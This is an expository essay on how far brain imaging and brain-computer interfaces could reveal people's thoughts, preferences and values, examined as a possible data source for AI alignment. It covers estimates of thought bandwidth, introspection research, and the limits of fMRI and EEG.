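# How far brain imaging and brain-computer interfaces can capture a person's thoughts, preferences and values

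## What reading a person's thoughts and values would mean

Neuroimaging measures the brain's activity or structure, usually from outside the skull. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain signals and turns them into data or into commands for a computer. Doctors and scientists use these tools mostly to diagnose illness, study how the brain works and restore some speech or movement to paralysed people. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also used brain recordings to estimate what a person is seeing, hearing or trying to say. This work raises the larger question of whether a machine could learn what a person thinks and wants from the brain itself, rather than from the person's words and actions.

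Some of the people who ask this question work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Developers first train today's chatbots to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust it towards answers that raters would score highly. When a rater picks one answer over another, the record includes only her choice, and omits whether she hesitated, disliked both answers or was distracted.

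In January 2023, sixteen researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways in which neurotechnology might help with AI alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, their write-up, introduces one of its six groups of ideas with the premise that human outputs such as text and images "represent a tiny fraction of our intentions, thought processes, and values". Nobody at the workshop measured that fraction, and it is not obvious what one would measure, since values, unlike words, have no agreed unit. The write-up also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any single participant's view.

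In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) similarly thinks that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and he proposes training AI models on brain recordings as well. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) draw the problem as a causal diagram. Brain activity produces the text that developers train on, but it also produces other behaviour that they mostly don't use, such as where people look or what they say when asked to think aloud. The thoughts and feelings behind all this are hidden variables that AI models can rarely access.

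Information missing from the internet does not necessarily require brain recording, because it may be cheap to get by asking people or pointing a camera at their eyes. Of the three kinds of data that Mineault and colleagues want to collect, only one requires a brain recording. In an earlier roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue that brain data would be worth collecting where behaviour cannot reveal the information, or where brain data cost less per bit than behavioural data.

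### Content, preference and value

Suppose Ruth, who cares about animals, is at a lunch counter that sells a chicken sandwich and a lentil soup. Someone who wants to "read her mind" could be trying to learn any of three things.

One is her *mental content*, meaning what a thought, image or feeling is about at a given moment. In the half-minute before she orders lunch, this might include the smell of the chicken, the price of the soup, an image of a battery farm from a documentary, and much that is unrelated to lunch, such as an email she forgot to answer.

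Another is her *preference*, meaning her ranking of one option over another. If she orders soup instead of a sandwich, or rates the soup seven out of ten and the sandwich five, she has shown a preference for the soup. She may have put little thought into this preference, and it may change by the next day.

A *value* is a lasting standard that shapes many of a person's preferences and that the person would endorse on reflection. Ruth's concern for animals, for example, affects what she eats for lunch, which shoes she buys, how she votes on farm regulation and what she does about the mice in her kitchen.

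A person's thoughts, preferences and values can easily differ from one another. On Monday Ruth orders the soup because it is cheaper, without thinking about animals. On Tuesday she orders it because of the animals. Her preference is the same on both days, so a record of her orders would not show the difference. On Friday she is tired, orders the chicken, and later feels bad about it. That order expresses a real preference, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she had stopped caring about animals. Philosophers do not take the connections between these states for granted. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) lists as separate questions how desire relates to preference and choice, and how it relates to the values people ascribe to courses of action.

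Thoughts, preferences and values also differ in how a reading can be checked. To score a machine's estimate, a researcher needs *ground truth*, an independent record of what the person thought or preferred. This is easy to get for some mental content, because the researcher can show Ruth a picture and knows which picture it was. For a preference, the researcher can watch what she picks. For a value, there is no single event to compare the estimate against. Ruth would have to think it over, and her report afterwards would be one more piece of behaviour.

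### States that happen and states that last

A second distinction, between occurrent and dispositional states, applies to all these targets. An *occurrent* state is happening now, while a *dispositional* state is a standing readiness to think, choose or act in some way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and has the belief at the front of her mind. The rest of the time she still holds it as a dispositional belief. Most of a person's beliefs are dispositional at any moment because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on belief, only a few of the vast number of things a person believes can be at the front of the mind at once.

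The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire similarly describes a person with a desire as someone who tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. For example, if Nora wants tea, she will typically make herself a cup and feel the urge for one until she does.

Ruth's flash of the battery farm and her craving when she smells the chicken are occurrent. Her readiness to take soup over chicken on most days is dispositional, and her concern for animals is almost entirely so. She has that concern even when she is asleep or filling in a tax form. It consists in how she would think, feel and choose in a great many situations, most of which have not come up and some of which never will. A twinge of pity at the counter is one effect of her concern and a small sample of it.

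A half-hour recording of Ruth's brain can at best capture the mental states that occurred during that time. An experimenter can make relevant thoughts more likely by showing her pictures of farm animals or asking about them, but this elicits her disposition only in response to those pictures and questions.

### What there is to record

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. When a neuron's inputs push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a *spike*, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, junctions where the neuron passes its signal to other neurons, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much an arriving spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage. A change in a synapse's strength can last long after the activity that caused it.

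An electrode with its tip close to a neuron can pick up that neuron's spikes. From further away, single spikes are too small and too brief to detect, but an electrode can still pick up the summed electrical field of very many neurons that receive input at about the same time. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures this field with electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), as Donoso explains, measures the brain's metabolic activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow and oxygenation. The scanner gives one value for each *voxel*, the smallest block of tissue it can measure separately. Both EEG and fMRI therefore record the combined effects of many neurons, rather than individual neurons or thoughts.

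### Encoding models and decoders

Drawing a conclusion about Ruth from such a recording requires a statistical model, which can work in either of two directions. An *encoding model* predicts brain activity from a stimulus or a thought. A *decoder* estimates a stimulus, word, intention or choice from brain activity. Decoders can estimate more than what a person is seeing, and *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* explicitly includes internal states among their possible targets.

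The simplest versions of both are weighted sums. Let $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ stand for features of a picture, such as its brightness or whether it contains an animal, and let $r_v$ be the response of voxel $v$. A linear encoding model predicts

$$\hat{r}_v = \sum_j w_{vj}\, f_j ,$$

with one set of weights $w$ for each voxel. A linear decoder goes the other way. It computes

$$s = \sum_v u_v\, r_v$$

and returns "cat" if $s$ is above some threshold and "dog" if it is below. The example comes from Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. The researcher chooses the weights $u$ that work best on one set of recordings and then tries the decoder on recordings that played no part in the fitting. If it still does reliably better than chance, the brain region contains information that separates the two pictures.

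This result is weaker than it sounds because two photographs with different pixels produce different patterns of activity even in the retina, well before the visual system has sorted animals into kinds. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that to show a region separates cats from dogs in general, one has to train the decoder on some cats and dogs and test it on others. Similarly, a decoder that tells Ruth's response to the soup from her response to the sandwich may depend only on the difference between orange and brown. A decoder of her food preferences would have to work on foods outside its training set, and a decoder of her concern for animals, if trained on her responses to lunch, would also have to work on her responses to shoes.

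A map of a decoder's weights is also a poor guide to where in the brain the information sits. Suppose one voxel carries signal plus noise, $r_1 = s + n$, and its neighbour carries only the same noise, $r_2 = n$. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, since $r_1 - r_2 = s$, and so gives a large weight to a voxel that contains no information about cats or dogs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation", so even a perfect decoder leaves open how the brain arrived at the information.

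### Activity, actions and the recording

Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, offers a notation for what brain recordings might add. He writes $B(t)$ for a person's brain activity over time, $A(t)$ for the person's observable actions, and $B^*(t)$ for the available recording, which approximates $B(t)$. He treats $A(t)$ as a subset of $B(t)$, reasoning that all voluntary actions originate in brain activity. This makes sense as a claim about information, since someone who knew all of $B(t)$ could in principle work out what the person did. Taken literally it is odd, because a spoken word is sound in the air rather than activity in the brain.

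The recording $B^*(t)$ only partly overlaps with the actions $A(t)$. A good decoder may recover some of Ruth's words from the recording and miss others. Donoso is interested in the surplus, which is in $B^*(t)$ but not in $A(t)$. He hypothesizes that this surplus exists and that AI models could use it. When someone is choosing their next word, he suggests, it could include expected reward, confidence, effort and the alternatives they are considering. At the lunch counter, $A(t)$ is "the soup, please", and the surplus might include how close Ruth came to ordering the chicken.

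Brain recordings probably contain some information that behavior doesn't reveal. An fMRI recording, for example, contains traces of the heartbeat, which a person's choices don't reveal. But there is little evidence that this extra information is useful for learning about anything like values. Donoso himself rates the amount of existing research on training models with valuation signals as low. In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues mention one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI data from people making moral decisions. It found no effect, though they add that the dataset may have been too small.

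$A(t)$ also includes only what the person did, and leaves out what they would have done if asked. Ruth might have been happy to say "I nearly had the chicken" if someone had asked. Once she says it, that fact becomes part of $A(t)$, and the advantage of the recording shrinks. The hypothesis is strongest for things that Ruth cannot report or would misreport, but ground truth is also hardest to obtain for those things.

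### What activity leaves out

Even a perfect recording, with $B^*(t)$ equal to $B(t)$, would capture only activity, and much of what a person knows and cares about is probably stored in the brain's structure. The dominant view is that a long-term memory consists of a pattern of connections and synaptic strengths. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists and found that 70.5% agreed that long-term memories mainly reside there, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. Only about one in thirteen of the researchers they reached by email responded, so the figure is a rough guide to opinion in the field. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in memory storage, but that conclusive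 evidence is still lacking.

The evidence that memories do not need ongoing brain activity is stronger. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient's body and stop the blood flow, and the brain's electrical activity can cease. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that people can still recall long-term memories afterwards. An accurate recording of brain activity during the arrest could therefore be almost flat even though the patient's long-term memories were intact.

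Stored memories appear in brain activity when something triggers their recall. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* (Rao-Ruiz, Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes sparse groups of neurons that become highly active during learning. Researchers think strengthened connections among these neurons reactivate the group at recall. If Ruth's documentary left such a trace, a recording could contain signs of it when the smell of chicken reminds her of the film, but perhaps none while she works on spreadsheets.

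These findings concern memories, but it is fairly safe to infer that preferences and values lie in the brain's structure in the same way, since people learn many of them and keep them through sleep and anaesthesia. A map of that structure may still not be enough to read them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents what reading out a memory might require beyond a static snapshot of the brain, and 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity.

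A project to learn Ruth's values from her brain depends on several steps. She expresses her thoughts in words and actions, which may leave out something worth knowing. Researchers record her neural activity, decode the signal, and infer her preferences and values from the decoded content. Information lost at any step limits what later steps can recover.

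## How much of what people think they express

The January 2023 workshop started from the premise that text and images represent a tiny fraction of what people think. That could mean that people never say most of their thoughts aloud, or that thinking contains far more information than words and actions do. Either could be true without the other. Someone might keep nine thoughts in ten to herself, none of them richer than the one she voiced. Or she might comment on everything that crossed her mind and still leave out nearly all of it, because each remark was a thin summary of a detailed experience.

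### How long people talk

Nobody has a good way to count thoughts, so the nearest evidence on unspoken ones is how much of the day people spend talking. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues published the first data on how many words people speak in a day. Participants wore a recorder that switched on for short periods, such as thirty seconds five times an hour, without their knowing when. The researchers counted the wearer's words in transcripts of the recordings and scaled the count up to a seventeen-hour waking day. Eight words per thirty-second clip, for example, makes 960 words an hour and 16,320 a day. Women averaged 16,215 words and men 15,669, but all 396 participants were college students and most of them lived in Austin, Texas.

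Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men*, repeated the exercise with 2,197 people aged 10 to 94, from 22 separate samples in four countries. Women averaged 13,349 words a day and men 11,950. Fortune (2026) gives the overall average as 12,792. Mehl, who worked on both studies, recalls in the University of Arizona's *Are we talking less* that he told his colleague there had to be a mistake, but the result held when she rechecked it. Across the samples, the daily count fell by 338 words a year between 2005 and 2019. The samples range from students to new fathers to people with arthritis, so some of that decline may come from differences in who was recorded each year.

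The time people spend talking each day depends on how fast they speak as well as how many words they say. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for narrating a presentation. At that pace, the newer average of 12,792 words a day takes 80 minutes, or about 8% of a seventeen-hour day. The older figure of roughly 16,000 words takes 100 minutes, or 10%. Conversation may well be faster than narration. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) assumes about four words a second, which would reduce the time for the newer average to 53 minutes, or 5%.

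Tidwell and colleagues estimate that individuals speak anywhere from under 100 to over 120,000 words a day. At 160 words a minute, the most talkative person would be speaking for more than twelve hours a day. The extremes are probably not accurate, since the researchers extrapolated from less than three hours of audio for the average participant.

Writing probably adds only a little for most people. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed 51 words a minute on average. If Ruth types 2,000 words of email and messages a day, which is a guess, that takes her 39 minutes, or another 4% of her waking time. Together with speech at the narration pace, putting things into words would take up about 12% of it.

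That is a share of time. Treating it as a share of thoughts assumes that people think at a steady pace while awake and that a minute of talk expresses a minute of thought. Neither assumption is very plausible. Ruth may tell the same story to four people, or chat inattentively while planning dinner, so her word count would overstate how much of her thinking she expresses. But "I'm thinking of moving to Leeds" takes two seconds to say and may sum up a month of thinking. She also expresses some thoughts without words, for instance by ordering the soup. Still, these errors would have to be very large and in one direction for people to be saying most of what they think, so the claim is probably true of the number of thoughts. Much of what goes unexpressed is presumably mundane, such as wondering where the keys are, and may not be worth capturing.

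### Ten bits per second

Measuring the information in thought requires a unit. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning which of $N$ equally likely possibilities is true takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so a free choice among eight soups is worth three. When some possibilities are likelier than others, with probabilities $p_i$, the average is lower:

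$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

If nine in ten customers order the chicken sandwich and the rest order soup, an order conveys only about 0.47 bits on average, because the cook could usually have guessed it.

Psychologists began to measure people in these terms soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number. This implies that people gain information at a constant rate. Fitts then took a similar approach to the speed and accuracy of hand movements.

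Zheng and Meister collect such measurements from the better part of a century and add calculations of their own. Their typing example goes as follows. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second, and a word averages about five characters. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits. English is much more predictable than that. After "the soup, pleas" the next letter tells the reader almost nothing, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that English averages only about one bit per character. So the typist's rate is

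$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}} .$$

Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which shows that they depend on the predictability of ordinary text. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister expresses the same result as the number of different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second, which is about 1,000, or about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$).

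Other activities give similar answers in Zheng and Meister's calculations.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrating English at 160 words a minute | about 13 characters at 1 bit each | 1 s | 13 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 |

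The estimates agree less closely than the headline suggests. Zheng and Meister's own list also includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. At the low end, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that cognitive control, the process that selects what reaches the conscious mind, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second.

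The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites one estimate of about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and another of about 13 for its words. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* ignores predictability and allots eight bits to every character, which puts four words a second at about 190 bits per second, still far below a million.

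The senses take in information much faster than behaviour uses it. A single cone cell, one of the eye's colour-sensitive light detectors, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has around 6 million of them, so Zheng and Meister put their total capacity at 1.6 billion bits per second. The roughly one million nerve fibres leaving the eye can carry 100 million bits per second or less. Zheng and Meister divide a round billion by the ten bits per second of behaviour and get a ratio of 100 million to one.

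That ratio is a bit unfair because only the typist's figure allows for predictability. The eye's signals are predictable too, since neighbouring cones mostly pick up light from the same patch of wall. The ratio also compares the wrong things. The relevant comparison is between how fast Ruth thinks and how fast she can express it. The light falling on her retina is not something she thinks, and a developer could record it with a head-mounted camera.

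### If thought is that slow

Zheng and Meister believe that thought is about as slow as behaviour. One of their arguments uses the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player thinks of something and a guesser tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the player was choosing among at most about a million ($2^{20}$) things. A player who takes a few seconds to choose has therefore thought at 10 bits per second or less.

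If Zheng and Meister are right that people think at no more than 10 bits per second, Ruth's seventeen waking hours contain at most about 612,000 bits of thought, or 77 kilobytes. If she speaks the average 12,792 words a day, with five characters to a word and one bit to a character, her speech contains about 64,000 bits, only a tenth of the total. This is close to the share of her time she spends talking because the calculation assumes that thought and speech run at similar rates. But the part she keeps to herself is under 70 kilobytes a day, far less than one photograph on her phone. Even that is a high estimate, because Zheng and Meister think people need the full 10 bits per second only in the most demanding situations.

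A faster connection to the brain may not release a flood of unexpressed thought. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having such a flood the "Musk illusion", after Elon Musk, who has said that his company Neuralink aims to create a high-bandwidth interface because communicating through one's fingers is too slow. Their explanation is that a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so she feels as though she could have them all at once, although she has them one at a time. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

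A few bits can still matter a great deal. Whether Ruth would want doctors to keep her on a ventilator after a severe stroke is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, but her family might desperately want to know it. Bits measure how many alternatives a message rules out, regardless of how much anyone cares which one is true. So the slow-thought view, if correct, undermines the argument that brain data would be valuable because people leave so much thought unexpressed. A particular unexpressed thought could still be valuable, but the view also makes it more likely that one could learn that thought by asking.

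Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that a short sentence can also convey much more than the bits it contains when both speakers share a language, a history and a situation. If Ruth says "the usual" to someone who has served her for years, he knows what to make, but a developer with only the transcript does not. Even people who share a vocabulary can mean different things by the same word. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, describe research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that others meant the same thing they did.

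### Objections to the estimate

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded Rubik's cube solving to argue that slow fingers and tongues are not what holds the mind back. The solver inspects the cube, which requires little movement, and then solves it from memory. If the hands were the bottleneck, inspection should take much less time than solving, but skilled solvers split their time about equally. In the record attempt that Zheng and Meister analyse, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube and about 7.3 seconds turning it.

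A better objection is that they leave out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, offers a number. Take 14 groups of joints, allow each only ten positions, and update them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then requires

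$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465\ \text{bits per second}.$$

Angle works at Paradromics, which builds implanted BCIs, so he has a commercial interest in high data rates, but the arithmetic is fine.

Zheng and Meister deliberately exclude details such as how hard a typist strikes a key, which they count as noise because it doesn't change the text. They also distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain", which works with the few bits needed to control behaviour. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, where he calls the argument "pretty airtight". Angle is less willing to separate the outer and inner brain. In his example, a player shoots a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. The decision is one bit per picture, but the player also experiences aiming, throwing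 and watching the ball, and Angle thinks all of this belongs to the player's inner life.

The 465 bits per second of posture seem of little use for learning what someone values, but the measure also counts more useful information as noise. If Ruth pauses for a second before saying "the soup, please", the pause doesn't change her order, so on this measure it carries no information. Yet it is some evidence of how close she came to ordering the chicken, and Donoso hopes to find this kind of extra information in brain recordings. Because the measure counts only what affects the task, we can't use it to estimate how much of this information there is.

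Unconscious processing of images may also leave a great deal in the brain that nobody can report. Zheng and Meister consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. A kitten ordinarily sees edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw a range of about 40. Even if their brains learned the new range perfectly, they gained only $\log_2(180/40) \approx 2$ bits. This argument works well for the statistics of edges, which are much the same all over the visual field, but it has rather little bearing on, for example, a distaste that someone unknowingly acquired for a food in childhood. Zheng and Meister grant that unconscious stimuli could in principle shape the brain by a route that avoids the 10-bit limit, but they know of no convincing proposal for how.

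Zheng and Meister also regard the feeling of seeing a whole scene in rich detail as an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and people assume that the rest is sharp because it becomes sharp whenever they look at it. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table. But people can fail to describe something they have seen. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* cites a 2003 experiment by Landman and colleagues in which observers retained much more of a scene than they could voluntarily report.

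Jiang points out that every measurement behind the figure comes from people using a natural body to do a fixed task, which seems to be the main gap in the evidence. Even the cube inspection and Twenty Questions count only thoughts that contribute to an answer. If someone remembers an unanswered email while memorising a pack of cards, the memory adds nothing to their score. Jiang concludes that the size of any faster inner stream of thought "remains an empirical question". There is some evidence against such a stream. People who face two tasks at once have to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister says that in practice "we can have only one thought at a time". But this evidence is about deliberate work and doesn't rule out other thinking in the background.

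A low rate of thought would not make thoughts easy to record. Angle compares the problem to reading a number plate with a speed camera. The plate has only a few characters, but an eight-pixel camera can't capture them legibly.

### Sampling inner experience

Researchers have mostly had to ask people what goes on in their minds when they aren't speaking. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has done this since the 1970s with a beeper. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, the beeper sounds at random moments during a participant's ordinary day, and she notes what she was experiencing just before each beep. Within about a day, an interviewer goes through each moment with her and tries to separate what she experienced from what she assumes she must have experienced. Participants get better at this with practice, so the interviews also serve as training.

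Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, collected ten moments of inner experience from each of 30 students. Inner speech, meaning silently talking to oneself, occurred in 26% of the moments, visual imagery in 34% and feelings in 26%. In 22%, the students were attending to a sensation for its own sake, such as the coldness of a glass. The other common type, also at 22%, was what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought with no words or pictures, such as wondering whether the bus has gone. The figures add up to more than 100% because a moment could contain several types.

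People differ widely around these averages. Some students had no inner speech in any of their ten moments, while others had it in most of them. Ten moments is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a spread that wide. So a machine that decoded inner speech perfectly would capture a good part of one person's waking thought and almost none of another's. The results also give reason to doubt that thinking time can be converted into a word count, because some thoughts contain no words.

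All of this depends on whether people can describe their own experience accurately. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks they often can't. In surveys from the 1950s, most Americans said they dreamed mainly in black and white, while later generations say they dream in colour. He thinks film and television more likely changed people's opinions about their dreams than the dreams themselves. In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), he and Hurlburt interviewed a young woman named Melanie about her beeper samples and argued over how much of her account to believe. Schwitzgebel worried that she forgot details before the interview, filled the gaps with her own theories, and took cues from the questions.

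Hurlburt also thinks that people are unreliable about their experience in general, and he has met participants who were sure that they thought in words all the time until their samples showed hardly any thinking in words. But he argues that a description of one recent moment, given to a careful interviewer, is much more trustworthy than a generalisation. That comparison seems right, but it doesn't establish how accurate the descriptions are, since nobody has an independent record of Melanie's experience to check them against. The two men still disagreed at the end of the book.

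Evidence that doesn't rely on introspection gives some indirect support to Hurlburt's findings on wordless thought. Xie and Alanwar review studies of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people believe. This makes it credible that healthy people sometimes think without words, but it doesn't show that they do so in 22% of moments.

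Doubts about introspection don't favour either side of the bandwidth argument. If people are bad at judging their own experience, Zheng and Meister can more easily dismiss the feeling of a vast inner life. But a participant's report that only one thing was on her mind at the beep is no more reliable, because she may have had other thoughts and forgotten them before she could write them down.

People are even less reliable when they explain why they did something. In an experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons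 often give a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way. They were much less sceptical about whether people know what they are attending to, feeling or planning. On their view, Ruth may be right that she pictured the battery farm while ordering, but wrong that this was why she chose the soup. A brain recording that confirmed that she pictured the farm would not by itself show whether doing so affected her choice.

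## What scanners and consumer headsets detect through the skull

Whether a recording could show that Ruth pictured the battery farm depends first on what a sensor can detect from outside her head. Each method loses different information. EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG) detect the electric and magnetic fields that active neurons produce. fMRI, near-infrared light and functional ultrasound detect changes in the brain's blood supply, which follow neural activity by a few seconds.

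### From neural activity to blood oxygen

When neurons in a patch of the brain become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby arteries widen and bring in more blood. Blood carries oxygen on a protein called haemoglobin. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen is weakly magnetic, so it disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and slightly weakens the signal from the tissue around it. fMRI detects changes in the amount of this depleted haemoglobin, and researchers call the result the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

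If active neurons only used up oxygen, activity would make the signal fall. It usually rises, because the extra blood brings more oxygen than the neurons need. According to *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, classical experiments on the sensory areas found that blood flow rose about two to four times as much as oxygen use did. Suppose that resting tissue takes 40% of the oxygen from the blood passing through it, and that a stimulus then raises oxygen use by 15% and blood flow by 40%. The share of oxygen that the tissue takes becomes

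$$0.40 \times \frac{1.15}{1.40} \approx 0.33 ,$$

so the blood contains less depleted haemoglobin than before and the signal goes up. If blood flow had risen by only 5%, the share would have been $0.40 \times 1.15 / 1.05 \approx 0.44$. The signal would then have gone down, although the neurons were using more oxygen.

The same paper found that the BOLD signal and oxygen use can indeed change in opposite directions across the human cortex. A falling signal is particularly hard to interpret. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* describes substantial evidence that the signal falls when some neurons inhibit others, but also suggestions that large increases in activity, such as those during seizures, can make it fall. A decoder can still use such a signal as long as the same pattern recurs whenever the person sees or thinks the same thing.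 The problem is more serious for anyone using the brightness of a brain region to measure how strongly Ruth wants the chicken.

The blood supply also responds slowly. After a brief burst of neural activity, the BOLD signal peaks about five seconds later and takes roughly another ten to settle. Faster scanning doesn't shorten this response. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by a team based mostly at a company in the field, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the time between images, such as two seconds, from the duration of the response. At 160 words a minute, a listener hears about 27 words in ten seconds, so the responses to all of them overlap in the same voxel.

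### How many neurons one voxel averages

An fMRI voxel is usually a cube with sides of two or three millimetres. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 16 billion neurons in roughly 550 cubic centimetres of grey matter, which works out at 29,000 per cubic millimetre. The density varies a good deal from place to place. Researchers at Harvard and Google found only about 16,000 neurons when they mapped a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. At a round figure of 30,000, a 3 mm voxel contains

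$$27\ \text{mm}^3 \times 30{,}000\ \frac{\text{neurons}}{\text{mm}^3} = 810{,}000\ \text{neurons}.$$

| Side of the voxel | Volume | Neurons at 30,000 per mm³ | Neurons at 16,000 per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm, a common size | 27 mm³ | 810,000 | 432,000 |
| 2.6 mm, in one language study that Yang and colleagues cite | 17.6 mm³ | 527,000 | 281,000 |
| 0.8 mm, in many scans with a strong (7-tesla) magnet | 0.51 mm³ | 15,400 | 8,200 |
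| 0.4 mm, near the finest so far | 0.064 mm³ | 1,900 | 1,000 |

These counts are for a voxel that lies entirely within the cortex. The cortex is only two to four millimetres thick, so a 3 mm voxel often includes some of the white matter beneath it or the fluid around it.

Averaging can erase a difference. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel fire more when Ruth looks at the soup, and the other half fire more when she looks at the chicken. If the mixture is perfectly even, the voxel gives the same value for both dishes, and no analysis of that voxel can tell them apart. Real mixtures are probably rarely that even, and a decoder can add up slight imbalances across thousands of voxels, which is one reason fMRI decoders can work.

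Smaller voxels average the activity of fewer neurons, but they also produce less signal. A 0.4 mm voxel contains about 1/420 as much tissue as a 3 mm voxel. Researchers compensate with stronger magnets and longer scans, and often image only part of the brain. At this resolution, a head movement of half a millimetre moves every voxel onto different tissue. Veins also carry the change in blood oxygen away from the active neurons, so some of the signal comes from places with little neural activity.

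### Why EEG cannot locate its sources exactly

EEG electrodes record electrical activity, so their readings aren't delayed by the slow response of blood flow, and a research system may take more than a thousand readings a second. The signal comes from large groups of neurons that are active in sync, according to *Comparison of EEG Signal Spectral Characteristics Obtained with Consumer- and Research-Grade Devices*. If neighbouring neurons are active out of sync, their contributions largely cancel before they reach the scalp.

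The skull conducts electricity poorly, so currents from the brain spread sideways on their way out. Each electrode therefore picks up activity from an area several centimetres across. Working backwards from the scalp to the brain is known as the inverse problem. If $x$ is a list of the strengths of all the sources in the brain, and $y$ is a list of the electrode readings, then

$$y = Lx ,$$

where the table of numbers $L$ gives how strongly each source affects each electrode. Suppose a researcher divides the cortex into 5,000 patches and uses 128 electrodes. That leaves 5,000 unknowns and only 128 equations. There are then at least 4,872 independent patterns of activity $z$ that cancel out at every electrode, so that $Lz = 0$. Adding any of them to the true activity leaves the readings exactly as they were:

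$$L(x + z) = Lx .$$

The same problem arises with a single electrode midway between two sources. If it reads 10, the sources might have strengths of 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 20 and −10. In a real brain, when the two facing walls of a fold in the cortex are active together, their currents point in opposite directions, and scalp electrodes may detect almost nothing.

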